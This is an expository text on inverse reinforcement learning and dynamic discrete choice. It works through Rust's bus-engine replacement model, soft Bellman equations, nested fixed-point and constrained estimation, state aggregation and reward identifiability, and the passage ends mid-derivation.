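# Recovering Reward Functions from Observed Choices by Aggregating States

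## Inferring rewards from sequences of choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what a decision-maker wants from a recorded sequence of situations and the action it took in each. The record does not include the reward, a number for how much the decision-maker gains or loses from each action in each situation. The task is to find a reward under which the observed behaviour makes sense. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a given reward and looks for good behaviour.

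Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice". The choices are discrete because the options form a finite list, and dynamic because today's choice changes tomorrow's situation. The standard example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), a study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust had the odometer readings and replacement dates, and wanted to infer the costs Zurcher had in mind, including the unrecorded cost of the goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down. A footnote in the paper calls this the "inverse" problem. Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to computer science in 2000.

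The usual reason for inferring a reward is that a table of past behaviour, though it describes what people do, may be useless once circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both literatures, give the example of Danish car taxes, which had been high for so long that past data offered little evidence of what a cut would do. Economists estimated what Danish drivers wanted from their cars and used this to compute how they would behave under other taxes. Computer scientists more often want the reward so that a machine can learn from it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the routes it recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better.

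### The decision problem

Both fields model the decision-maker, or agent, with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition law P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, a reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its discounted rewards, where a reward t periods away is multiplied by γᵗ.

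The analyst usually assumes a formula for the reward, r(s, a; θ), where θ stands for the unknown numbers in it, called the reward parameters.

A toy version of Zurcher's problem has four states, the mileages s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Keeping the engine earns −θ₁·s, since an older engine costs more to run, and raises the mileage by one, up to a maximum of 3. Replacing the engine earns −R and makes the next state 0. The true values are θ₁ = 1 and R = 2, and the discount factor is γ = 0.5. An analyst would see only the mileages and replacements, and would have to recover θ₁ and R from them.

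To choose well, the agent has to look past the immediate reward. The action value Q(s, a) is the reward from an action now plus the discounted value of behaving optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a; θ) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of arriving in state s′, which in the textbook version is the largest action value available there. The solution to the toy problem is then to always keep at mileages 0 and 1 and always replace at 2 and 3. At mileage 1, for instance, keeping is worth −2.29 and replacing −2.57.

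A sharp rule is a serious problem for statistical estimation. If a bus in the data reaches mileage 2 and keeps its engine, the true parameters assign that event probability zero. Shum, in *Lecture notes*, gives the example of a bus at 20,000 miles whose engine Zurcher replaces on one occasion and keeps on another, which a model with mileage alone cannot explain. Real records contain many such cases. Zurcher replaced engines in GMC buses of model year 1975 at mileages from 121,300 to 387,300.

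### Choice probabilities from unobserved payoffs

Rust addressed this by assuming that Zurcher knew things the analyst did not. For example, a mechanic might have reported an odd noise, or the workshop might have been full that week. In the model, each action a has an extra payoff ε(a), called a shock, which the agent sees before choosing but the analyst never sees. The agent then picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Everything the agent knows still fully determines its choice, which looks random only to the analyst.

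The mathematics stays simple because of some strong assumptions, which Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007) set out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*. The shock adds to the reward and does not interact with it. Shocks are independent across actions and periods, which rules out a persistent shock such as an engine that rattles for three months. Given the current state and action, the shock does not affect the next state. Aguirregabiria and Mira note that, in a model of retirement, additive shocks rule out the possibility that some people retire early because they value an extra pound of consumption less, for reasons the analyst cannot observe.

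The last assumption is that each shock follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail to the right. With mean zero and unit scale, the probability that a shock lies below x is exp(−exp(−x − c)), where c is about 0.577. This curve has a convenient property. Because the shocks are independent, the probability that every one of the totals Q(s, b) + ε(b) lies below x is the product of the separate probabilities, and the product collapses to

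exp(−exp(−x − c) · Σ_b exp Q(s, b)).

That is another Gumbel distribution, shifted to the right by log Σ_b exp Q(s, b). So the best total has exactly that mean, and this gives the value of a state before the agent has seen its shocks:

V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

The probability that a particular action a comes out on top takes one more step. Multiply the density of its total at x by the probability that all the other totals lie below x, then integrate over x. With the substitution u = exp(−x − c), the integrand becomes exp Q(s, a) · exp(−u Σ_b exp Q(s, b)), and the integral over positive u is

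π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Computer scientists call this formula the softmax and economists call it the multinomial logit. Every action has positive probability, actions with higher values are more likely, and the log odds of one action over another equal the difference between their action values.

Putting the new V into the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a; θ) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) log Σ_b exp Q(s′, b)

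It replaces the maximum over next actions in the ordinary recursion with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a smooth function that exceeds the maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

The equation has Q on both sides, but it always has exactly one bounded solution. Kang (2026) gives a short proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. If two guesses for Q differ by at most Δ, their log-sum-exps also differ by at most Δ. Averaging over next states cannot widen this gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to a guess therefore converges to the solution, with the error multiplied by at most γ each time. Ten rounds cut the error at least a thousandfold when γ = 0.5, but guaranteeing the same reduction takes about 690 rounds when γ = 0.99.

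### The same formulas from entropy

Computer scientists reached these equations without assuming any hidden payoffs. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) noted that an imperfect demonstrator usually matches no optimal policy, but matches many random policies on the quantities the analyst has chosen to measure. For the bus, those quantities could be the total mileage cost over the periods in which the engine stayed in, and the number of replacements. From all the policies whose averages on these quantities match the demonstrator's, Ziebart and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy. Entropy, H = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely.

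Solving this constrained problem introduces a multiplier for each average that the policy must match. These multipliers serve as the reward parameters θ, and the policy is a softmax over values that satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the full derivation and show that the constrained problem yields the same estimates as maximum likelihood when rewards are linear in θ.

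Another way to reach the result is to give the agent itself a taste for randomness, by adding H to its reward in every period. At a given state it then chooses probabilities q_a to maximise

Σ_a q_a Q(s, a) − Σ_a q_a log q_a

subject to their summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q(s, a) − log q_a − 1 − η = 0, with η the multiplier on the constraint, so q_a is proportional to exp Q(s, a). That is the softmax. Substituting it back gives a maximum of log Σ_b exp Q(s, b), the same V as before.

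The word "causal" matters when the environment is random. Causal entropy measures only how unpredictable the actions are, each given what the agent knew at the time. The entropy of the whole history also includes the randomness of the transitions, so a policy that maximised it would tend to favour actions with uncertain outcomes because they are uncertain, as Gleave and Toyer explain. In the toy bus problem every transition is certain, so the distinction disappears.

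### The bus example solved

With θ₁ = 1, R = 2 and γ = 0.5, iterating the soft Bellman equation gives the following values. The last column shows what an agent that ignores future rewards (γ = 0) would do.

| Mileage s | Q(s, keep) | Q(s, replace) | V(s) | Probability of replacing | Same, with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.695 | −2.252 | −0.504 | 17.4% | 11.9% |
| 1 | −1.940 | −2.252 | −1.391 | 42.3% | 26.9% |
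| 2 | −3.049 | −2.252 | −1.880 | 68.9% | 50.0% |
| 3 | −4.049 | −2.252 | −2.099 | 85.8% | 73.1% |

We can check the probability of replacing at mileage 1. Keeping costs 1 now and leads to mileage 2, so its value is −1 + 0.5 × (−1.880) = −1.940. Replacing costs 2 and leads to mileage 0, so its value is −2 + 0.5 × (−0.504) = −2.252. The exponentials of these values are 0.144 and 0.105, so the probability of replacing is 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.144), or 42 per cent.

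The probability of replacement now rises gradually with mileage instead of jumping at mileage 2. Foresight makes replacement more likely at every mileage, because a new engine also saves money later. The log odds of keeping over replacing at mileage 0 are 1.56, and an analyst who ignored the choice's effect on later costs would mistake that number for the replacement cost R, whose true value is 2.

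The softening must also apply at every step of the recursion for the model to be consistent. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, also uses a softmax, but Rawat and Rust point out that it applies the softmax to the ordinary action values, which are calculated for an agent that expects no shocks in its later choices. This makes it a different model, although the gap is small in the bus example, where it would give a 19.3 per cent chance of replacement at mileage 0 and the consistent model gives 17.4 per cent.

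### One set of equations, two accounts of randomness

Kang proves that the two accounts are exactly equivalent when the Gumbel shocks have mean zero and unit scale and the entropy bonus has weight 1. Under these conditions, the same reward and discount factor produce the same action values, choice probabilities and distribution of observed histories, so no amount of data on states, actions and next states could distinguish the two accounts. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) also uses an entropy weight of 1.

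The normalisation is mostly harmless. Changing the mean of the shocks shifts every action value by the same constant, so the choice probabilities stay the same. The scale, which Rawat and Rust write as σ, does affect behaviour. As σ shrinks, the agent's choices approach the sharp rule, and as σ grows, they approach a uniform lottery. Fixing σ at 1 sets the units in which rewards are expressed, so R = 2 means a cost of twice the scale of the shocks.

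The two accounts explain the randomness differently. In the economists' account, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the agent never randomises, and the entropy term is the average of payoffs that the agent receives but the analyst cannot see. In the bus example, when the agent replaces at mileage 1, the shock to replacing averages 0.861, because the agent tends to replace when that shock is high. When it keeps, the shock to keeping averages 0.549. The average of these two values, weighted by how often the agent makes each choice, is 0.681, which is exactly the entropy of a 42–58 choice. In the account common in machine learning, the agent has a direct preference for mixing its actions, and 0.681 is the reward it gets from mixing.

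Rawat and Rust are sceptical of that preference because it is not clear to them why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention one possible defence, from Matějka and McKay, in which entropy represents the effort of learning about the options, but that model covers a single choice and does not extend easily to a sequence. Ziebart and colleagues did not really need the preference, because their derivation uses maximum entropy as a rule for the analyst, to avoid assuming more than the data support.

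The distinction matters in practice, even though the data cannot show which explanation is right. An apprentice could copy Zurcher by tossing a weighted coin, with a 42 per cent chance of replacement at mileage 1. If Zurcher liked randomness for its own sake, the apprentice does equally well by Zurcher's standards. If Zurcher was responding to noises from the engine, the apprentice does worse, because the coin is unrelated to the noises and the average gain of 0.681 from responding to them drops to zero.

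### Why large state spaces are hard

Four mileage states are easy to handle, but mileage is a crude summary of a bus engine's condition. Rust describes the engine as a portfolio of components, each with its own risk of failure. If an analyst tracked the wear of six components separately, each on a scale of ten levels, there would be 10⁶, or one million, states. A seventh component would make it ten million. In general, N grid points in each of d dimensions give N^d states. Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality.

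The computation grows faster than the number of states. Each round of the simple iteration takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or about 2 × 10¹² for the million states here. Policy iteration needs far fewer rounds, but each one solves a system of linear equations, and the operations required grow with the cube of the number of states. For a million states that is about 10¹⁸ operations, or eleven and a half days on a machine that performs a trillion per second. Adding the seventh component raises the time to 32 years. The standard likelihood method needs a new solution for every candidate θ.

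These figures are for problems in which any state can lead to any other. If each state has only a few possible successors, much less computation is needed, and real problems often have some structure of this kind. However, Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 result by Chow and Tsitsiklis that, for problems with continuous states and actions, the worst-case work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions whatever algorithm one uses. Problems with only a few possible actions may be an exception.

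The other half of the difficulty is a lack of data, which faster computers can't fix. Rust's estimates used 104 buses over 126 months, which gives at most 13,104 monthly observations. The actual number was lower because the company bought many of the buses partway through. With a million states, the observations could cover at most 1.3 per cent of them. The analyst would have no direct evidence about choices in the remaining states or where those choices lead. Data can be scarce even in the four-state bus example. In the long run the bus spends about 7 per cent of its time at mileage 3, where the agent keeps the engine only one time in seven, so a hundred periods of data would contain about one example of that choice.

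One response is to merge states. An aggregation map Π assigns each original state to one of n_s clusters, and the analyst solves the smaller problem with the clusters as states. Merging the million wear patterns into 100 clusters would reduce the cubic-time computation from 10¹⁸ operations to 10⁶, and the 13,104 observations would average about 131 per cluster. Economists already do something like this whenever they bin a continuous variable such as mileage or pension wealth. Geng, Nassif and Manzanares (2023) observe in *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that researchers usually choose the groups ad hoc or from knowledge of the field, without working out the error that merging causes. That error depends on which differences between states merging removes, and it is hard to know beforehand which ones matter.

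## Estimating reward parameters by nested fixed-point likelihood

For any θ, the softmax formula gives a probability for each recorded choice. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable. The action values in the softmax come from a planning problem that depends on θ, so each new θ requires solving a new problem. Rust's nested fixed-point method does this with two loops. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation at the current θ, and the outer loop uses the solution to find a better θ.

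### The partial log-likelihood

The data are N triples (sᵢ, aᵢ, s′ᵢ) of state, action and next state. In the toy bus problem, a month in which the agent keeps the engine at mileage 1 gives the triple (1, keep, 2). The model gives this triple the probability π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a), so the log-likelihood of the record splits into a sum of choice terms and a sum of transition terms. The reward parameters affect only the choice terms. The analyst can therefore estimate P first, by counting which states follow which, and then choose θ to maximise the average of the choice terms, which Geng and colleagues write as

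L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ; θ) − log Σ_b exp Q(sᵢ, b; θ) ]

L is the partial log-likelihood. Each term is the logarithm of a softmax probability, so L is always negative, and it is closer to zero when the model fits better. L still depends on the estimate of P through Q. Rust added a final stage that maximised the choice and transition terms together, but the estimates hardly changed.

In a very long record from the toy bus, L would be −0.562 at the true values θ₁ = 1 and R = 2. With R = 3 instead, it would be −0.614. Because L is an average per month, this difference adds up to 52 log units over 1,000 months, which makes the record more than 10²² times less probable under the wrong replacement cost.

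### The inner loop

The simplest inner loop is successive approximation, the repeated updating of a guess described earlier. Suppose the first guess for the toy problem is V = 0 at every mileage. Keeping the engine is then worth −s and replacing it is worth −2, so the new value is log(e⁰ + e⁻²) = 0.127 at mileage 0 and log(e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = −0.687 at mileage 1. In the second round, keeping at mileage 0 is worth 0.5 × (−0.687) = −0.343 and replacing is worth −2 + 0.5 × 0.127 = −1.937, which gives V(0) = −0.158.

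Newton's method gets there in fewer steps. It computes the choice probabilities from the current guess and holds them fixed for a moment, which turns the soft Bellman equation into a linear one:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a; θ) − log π(a | s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In the toy problem this is four equations in four unknowns. Solving them gives the exact value of following those choice probabilities forever. The next step recomputes the probabilities from the new values and solves the equations again. Rawat and Rust point out that, for this equation, this procedure is the same as policy iteration.

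| | V(0) | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.099 |
| Successive approximation, round 1 | 0.127 | −0.687 | −1.307 | −1.687 | 0.704 |
| Round 2 | −0.158 | −1.092 | −1.597 | −1.798 | 0.346 |
| Round 3 | −0.350 | −1.236 | −1.714 | −1.929 | 0.170 |
| Newton from the same guess, step 1 | −0.564 | −1.492 | −1.994 | −2.187 | 0.114 |
| Newton, step 2 | −0.504 | −1.391 | −1.880 | −2.099 | 0.0001 |

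After two Newton steps, the result matches the solution in the previous section to three decimals. Successive approximation takes about fourteen rounds to get as close.

With γ = 0.5, either successive approximation or Newton's method will do. Rust used a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, at which successive approximation needs about 69,000 rounds to guarantee a thousandfold reduction in the error. With Rust's 90 states and two actions, each round takes about 2 × 90² operations, for a total of roughly 1.1 billion. A Newton step with a standard linear solver takes about 90³, or 729,000, operations, and a few steps are enough. But the operations per Newton step grow with the cube of the number of states, so this advantage shrinks in larger problems. By the same rough count, three Newton steps would take as many operations as the 69,000 rounds at around 46,000 states.

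Newton's method is only guaranteed to converge this quickly near the solution, so Rust's program starts with successive approximation and switches to Newton's method when each round's change is close to γ times the previous one. At that point the remaining error is nearly the same in every state, and a single Newton step removes such an error. The toy problem has nearly reached this point after three rounds, when the errors in its four states are 0.154, 0.155, 0.166 and 0.170.

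### The outer loop and its gradient

The outer loop needs to know which way to move θ. It could solve the planning problem again at slightly different parameter values and compare the likelihoods, but this is slow and inexact. The implicit function theorem gives the slope directly. Since V satisfies the soft Bellman equation at every θ, both sides of the equation must change by the same amount when θ changes. Differentiating with respect to one parameter θₖ gives

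∂V(s)/∂θₖ = Σ_a π(a | s) [ ∂r(s, a; θ)/∂θₖ + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) ∂V(s′)/∂θₖ ]

This is again a linear system, with the same matrix as the Newton step. A program that has factorised the matrix to find V can reuse the factors, so computing the derivatives takes little extra time.

The equation has the same form as the equation for the value of a policy, with ∂r/∂θₖ as the monthly payoff. For the replacement cost R, that payoff is −1 in a month with a replacement and 0 otherwise. So ∂V(0)/∂R, which is −0.577 in the toy problem, is minus the expected discounted number of replacements for a bus that starts with a new engine.

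At mileage 1, a small increase in R changes the value of replacing at the rate −1 + 0.5 × (−0.577) = −1.289. The value of keeping changes at the rate −0.537, because the agent will probably have to buy an engine later at the higher price. The log odds of replacing therefore fall at a rate of 0.752 per unit of R, compared with exactly 1 if the agent ignored the future.

For one observation, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θₖ is ∂Q/∂θₖ for the chosen action minus the probability-weighted average of ∂Q/∂θₖ over all actions. Averaging these derivatives over the record gives the gradient of L. A common rule for choosing the step, from Berndt, Hall, Hall and Hausman, divides this gradient by the average of the squared derivatives. With several parameters, a matrix replaces the squared term. The rule doesn't require second derivatives, and a short enough step in the direction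 it gives always increases L.

The search on the very long toy record starts at R = 3, with θ₁ held at 1. The average gradient is −0.101 and the average squared gradient is 0.125, so the step is −0.81 and R moves to 2.19. The inner loop solves the problem again at the new R, and the second step brings R within 0.01 of its true value, 2. With a finite record, the search would settle at the likelihood maximum for that record, which would differ from the true value by some sampling error.

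### What Rust found in Madison

Rust used the 104 most recently purchased of 162 buses with maintenance records, which gave 8,156 monthly observations. The state was mileage since the last engine replacement, divided into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. In a typical month, a bus had a 35 per cent chance of staying in its bin, a 64 per cent chance of moving up one and a 1 per cent chance of moving up two. In the specification Rust reported most fully, the monthly running cost rose linearly with the bin number. Rust could not estimate the discount factor precisely from the data, so he fixed it at 0.9999. Changing it to 0.98 or 0.999999 barely changed the fit.

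A test rejected the hypothesis that all the buses had the same parameters, so Rust estimated the 1975 buses separately from the newer ones. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Newer buses (1979–1983) | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly observations | 3,864 | 4,292 |
| Estimated replacement cost, in units of the shocks' scale | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
| Estimated rise in monthly cost per bin, in thousandths of a unit | 4.83 (1.79) | 2.29 (0.64) |
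| Actual average replacement cost | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles, as Rust reports it | $3.75 | $1.70 |

Zurcher also supplied the actual cost of an engine replacement, which Rust used to convert the estimates to dollars. For the newer buses, dividing the actual cost of $9,499 by the estimated cost of 11.73 units makes one unit worth about $810. Multiplying this by the printed coefficient gives $3.91, slightly more than the $3.75 in the paper. Using Rust's $3.75, a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine cost $225 a month more to run than one with a new engine.

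These estimates explain why Zurcher replaced engines in the newer GMC buses 57,600 miles earlier on average than in the 1975 buses, even though the replacements cost about 25 per cent more. In the model, he thought the running costs of the newer buses rose more than twice as fast with mileage.

The fit was respectable for such a simple model. It predicted an average replacement mileage of about 288,000 for the 1975 buses, when the actual average was about 257,000 with a standard deviation of 65,000. There were so few observations beyond 300,000 miles that quadratic and cubic cost functions fitted about equally well, although the quadratic implied that the chance of replacement eventually falls and the cubic implied that it rises sharply. Rust showed Zurcher the competing curves and asked which best described his own behaviour. Zurcher chose the curves from the linear and square-root cost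 functions, where the chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8 per cent a month. Asking him was sensible, but it means that the estimate at high mileages rests on an interview rather than on his observed choices.

Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead, by comparing the model's fit with that of a model in which γ = 0. The forward-looking model fitted better, with a p-value of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 buses. Rust wrote that the data clearly reject the short-sighted model, which seems strong for the 1975 buses. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, recoded the model, reprocessed the raw records and found two types of error in the original analysis. According to the abstract of a later version of the paper, correcting the data processing changes the estimates modestly and leaves the p-values essentially the same.

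### The mileage bins as a hand-made aggregation

Rust's 90 bins were already an aggregation of states. An odometer reading can take hundreds of thousands of values, and the model treats a bus at 5,100 miles the same as one at 9,900. Rust chose the bins by hand, then checked the choice by re-estimating the model with 175 and 45 bins. With 175 bins, the estimated replacement cost for the newer buses was 11.726 instead of 11.727. The cost increase per bin fell by about half, as it should when each bin covers about half as many miles. The curves for the value of a bus and the chance of replacement looked identical.

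The width of the bins did no visible harm, but other tests in the paper are less reassuring about the state as a whole. In the raw odometer data, a bus that had travelled far in one month tended to travel far in the next, which contradicts the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant about the future. After binning, this pattern was no longer statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, and Rust attributed the difference to information lost in the bins.

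Rust also checked whether last month's decision helped to predict this month's at a given mileage, which it should not if the model is right. There was strong evidence that it did for the newer buses (p = 0.004), but not for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15). Rust suspected that the cause was lasting differences between individual buses. A finer mileage grid cannot capture these differences, because two buses that differ in this way can have exactly the same mileage.

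On an IBM PC in 1987, Rust's program took about 60 seconds to solve the 90-state problem in the inner loop and another three minutes to go through some 16,000 observations. But the linear solver's time grows with the cube of the number of states, so with 900 states the 60 seconds would become nearly 17 hours for every θ, while the time for the observations would barely change. Rust noted that a solver that used the structure of the bus problem, in which mileage can only rise gradually or return to zero, would take less than half as long.

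### Solving and estimating at the same time

The inner loop spends much of its computation on values of θ that the outer loop soon abandons. Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, proposed to avoid this by treating the state values as further unknowns. A general-purpose optimiser searches over θ and V together to maximise the likelihood, with the soft Bellman equation as a constraint. The toy problem then has six unknowns (two parameters and four state values) and four constraints, which need to hold only at the end of the search. Su and Judd showed that this approach gives the same estimates as the nested method, and in simulations of the bus problem it was up to a thousand times faster.

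However, the comparison was unfair to the nested method because Su and Judd had used only successive approximation for the inner loop. Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models”*, repeated the experiment with Rust's original combination of successive approximation and Newton steps. The discussion-paper version, Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015), gives the details. At γ = 0.995, Su and Judd's inner loop had averaged nearly 750,000 rounds per estimation, while Rust's combination averaged about 145 rounds and 55 Newton steps. With Rust's combination, the nested method took less than a tenth of a second, as did constrained optimisation. The nested method converged in all 1,250 runs at that discount factor, and constrained optimisation converged in 1,206.

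The nested method was faster than constrained optimisation on larger samples. With 175 mileage bins and a million observations, Iskhakov and colleagues' fitted trend lines give about 1.2 seconds for the nested method and 16 seconds for constrained optimisation. The nested method solves the planning problem without using the data, then looks up a probability for each observation. The constrained optimiser has to process the whole dataset repeatedly to compute derivatives for many more unknowns.

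Rust co-wrote the reply and so had a stake in the result, but the reason for the original gap is clear from the iteration counts. He and his co-authors also grant that constrained optimisation is easier to program, which can matter more than a few seconds of computing time. Neither approach shrinks the state space. With constrained optimisation, a million states would mean a million extra unknowns and a million constraints.

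### Taking the fixed point out of the search

Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found a way to do all the computationally intensive solving before the search for θ begins. It relies on a second way of computing the value of a policy. For a bus with a new engine, this method counts the months the bus will spend at each mileage, weighting a month t periods away by γᵗ. In the toy problem, under the agent's true choice probabilities, the discounted counts are 1.289, 0.532, 0.154 and 0.026 for mileages 0 to 3. The average monthly payoffs at those mileages, including the entropy term, are 0.114, −0.742, −1.380 and −1.733. The sum of each count times its payoff is −0.504, which is V(0).

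The counts depend on the policy and the transition law but not on θ. If θ changes and the policy stays fixed, only the payoffs change, and finding the new V(0) takes four multiplications. The same works for any weighted sum of state values. With weights w, the counts λ solve

λ = w + γ P_πᵀ λ

where P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and ᵀ means that its rows and columns trade places. The weighted sum of values then equals the sum of λ times the payoffs.

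This already speeds up the ordinary nested method. The gradient of the likelihood depends on the derivatives of V only through one weighted sum, so solving for a single λ can replace solving a separate linear system for each parameter. This saves almost no time in the bus problem, which has two parameters, but a neural network reward function may have hundreds. The nested method must still compute a new λ at every step because the policy changes with θ.

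To avoid this, Oğuz and Bray fix the policy at choice probabilities π̂ estimated directly from the data, as the older two-step methods do. According to the softmax formula, the log odds of two actions must equal the difference between their action values:

log π̂(a | s) − log π̂(b | s) = Q(s, a; θ) − Q(s, b; θ)

The toy problem has one such equation for each mileage. The method combines these equations into a few randomly weighted sums, slightly more than there are parameters. Each sum needs one λ, which the computer finds once and stores. The search then looks for the θ that minimizes the squared differences between the two sides of the sums, without solving a planning problem. Random weights lose some information, so a second round computes better weights from the first estimate. Oğuz and Bray prove that the result is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples if the transition law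 is already known.

*Recovering Reward Functions from Observed Choices by Aggregating States* tested its method on a simulated shop that decides each day how much stock to order. A neural network with about 90 parameters represented the cost of holding stock. With 540 states and a single starting point, the median run took 6 hours for the nested methods, which in the paper include two-step estimators, and about half a minute for the new method. With 5,400 states, the medians were 115 hours and 15 minutes. At that size, 62 per cent of the runs with Rust's method hit the seven-day time limit.

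On the 540-state problem, the best run of each method recovered between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation in the true cost function, except for constrained optimisation, which recovered 58 per cent. Most individual runs did badly whatever the method, because fitting a neural network involves many local optima where the search can get stuck. Restarts that take little computation are therefore valuable, and the new method can reuse the stored λ for every one.

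The advantage depends on the reward being a nonlinear function of θ. When it is linear, as in Rust's main model, two-step methods can already do their time-consuming solving once at the start, and Oğuz and Bray say that their method offers no meaningful improvement. Their method also keeps every state. For a real supply chain with 54,000 states, computing the stored vectors took almost three and a half hours, after which each start of the search took 1.4 minutes on average. Even with more than a million observations, there were too many states to estimate the choice probabilities by counting, so Oğuz and Bray used a separate neural network. They had already merged states by hand to reach 54,000, sorting demand at each shop into five levels and the stock of other products into three, and cutting off the focal product's stock at 149 units.

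## When choices determine the reward and when they do not

The estimators in the previous section search for the reward parameters that best explain the recorded choices. They recover the true reward only if no other reward explains the choices equally well. When the analyst places no restrictions on the reward function, infinitely many other rewards always fit equally well, and more data does not rule them out.

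A reward is identified when it is the only one consistent with the choice probabilities. To separate identification from sampling error, suppose the record is endless, so the analyst knows every choice probability and the transition law exactly. Suppose for now that the analyst also knows the discount factor.

### What choice probabilities reveal

The log odds of two actions equal the difference between their action values, so the choice probabilities determine these differences within each state, but not the level of the values. In the toy bus problem, the log odds of keeping the engine over replacing it are 1.557, 0.312, −0.797 and −1.797 at mileages 0 to 3. Adding 100 to both action values at mileage 3 would not change these four numbers.

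The probabilities in each state sum to one, so with |S| states and |A| actions there are |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities and |S||A| rewards to find. There is therefore one more reward than free probability in each state. The toy problem, for example, has four free probabilities and eight rewards.

A decision-maker who always chose the action with the highest value would reveal even less. Their choices would show which action was best in each state but not by how much, and a reward of zero everywhere would be consistent with any behaviour.

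### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Suppose the city pays Zurcher 0.5 for every engine replacement and charges him 1 for every month that a bus starts with a new engine. With γ = 0.5, next month's charge is worth 0.5 today, so it cancels the payment. Zurcher has no reason to change any decision, although his rewards are now different.

The same trick works with any function h that assigns a number to each state. The agent receives γh(s′) on the way to state s′ and pays h(s′) on arrival, which makes the new reward

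r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Behaviour stays the same because the action value for r′ is Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − h(s). This lowers the values of both actions in a state by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities do not change. The log-sum-exp V also falls by h(s), so substituting Q′ into the soft Bellman equation for r′ cancels the γh(s′) terms and leaves Q(s, a) − h(s). The equation has only one solution, so Q′ is the action value for r′.

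No other rewards produce the same choices. If two rewards give the same choice probabilities, their action values can differ only by a function of the state. Calling that function −h and solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward gives the formula above. Computer scientists call this kind of change to a reward "potential-based shaping". In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove the equivalent result that, for any choice of state values V, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

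One member of the family comes directly from the observed choice probabilities. Setting h equal to V gives r′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is log π(a | s), so the logarithm of those probabilities is a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. Every state has value zero under this reward because the probabilities in each state sum to one. An agent that looks ahead therefore behaves exactly like one that doesn't.

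The table gives three rewards for the toy problem that all lead to the same choices when γ = 0.5.

| Mileage | True reward, keep | True reward, replace | log π, keep | log π, replace | Keeping set to zero, keep | Keeping set to zero, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.191 | −1.748 | 0 | −1.125 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.549 | −0.861 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −1.169 | −0.372 | 0 | 2.125 |
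| 3 | −3 | −2 | −1.951 | −0.153 | 0 | 3.125 |

A new engine costs Zurcher 2 at every mileage, but an analyst who treated log π as his costs would conclude that it costs him 1.748 at mileage 0 and 0.153 at mileage 3.

Some questions have the same answer whichever of these rewards is the true one. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting point, so the differences between policies stay the same. For a bus with a new engine, never replacing the engine earns −1.75 in discounted rewards and replacing it every month earns −4. Under log π the figures are −1.246 and −3.496, so the gap is 2.25 in both cases. The gap is preserved only if the transition law and the discount factor don't change. A later section covers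 what happens when they do.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually make the reward unique by assuming that they already know it for one action in every state, called the anchor action. This supplies exactly the |S| missing numbers. The calculation goes back to Hotz and Miller in 1993, who used choice probabilities to replace unknown values. Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the value of a state equals the anchor's action value minus the log probability of choosing the anchor. If A is the anchor and g(s) its known reward, then

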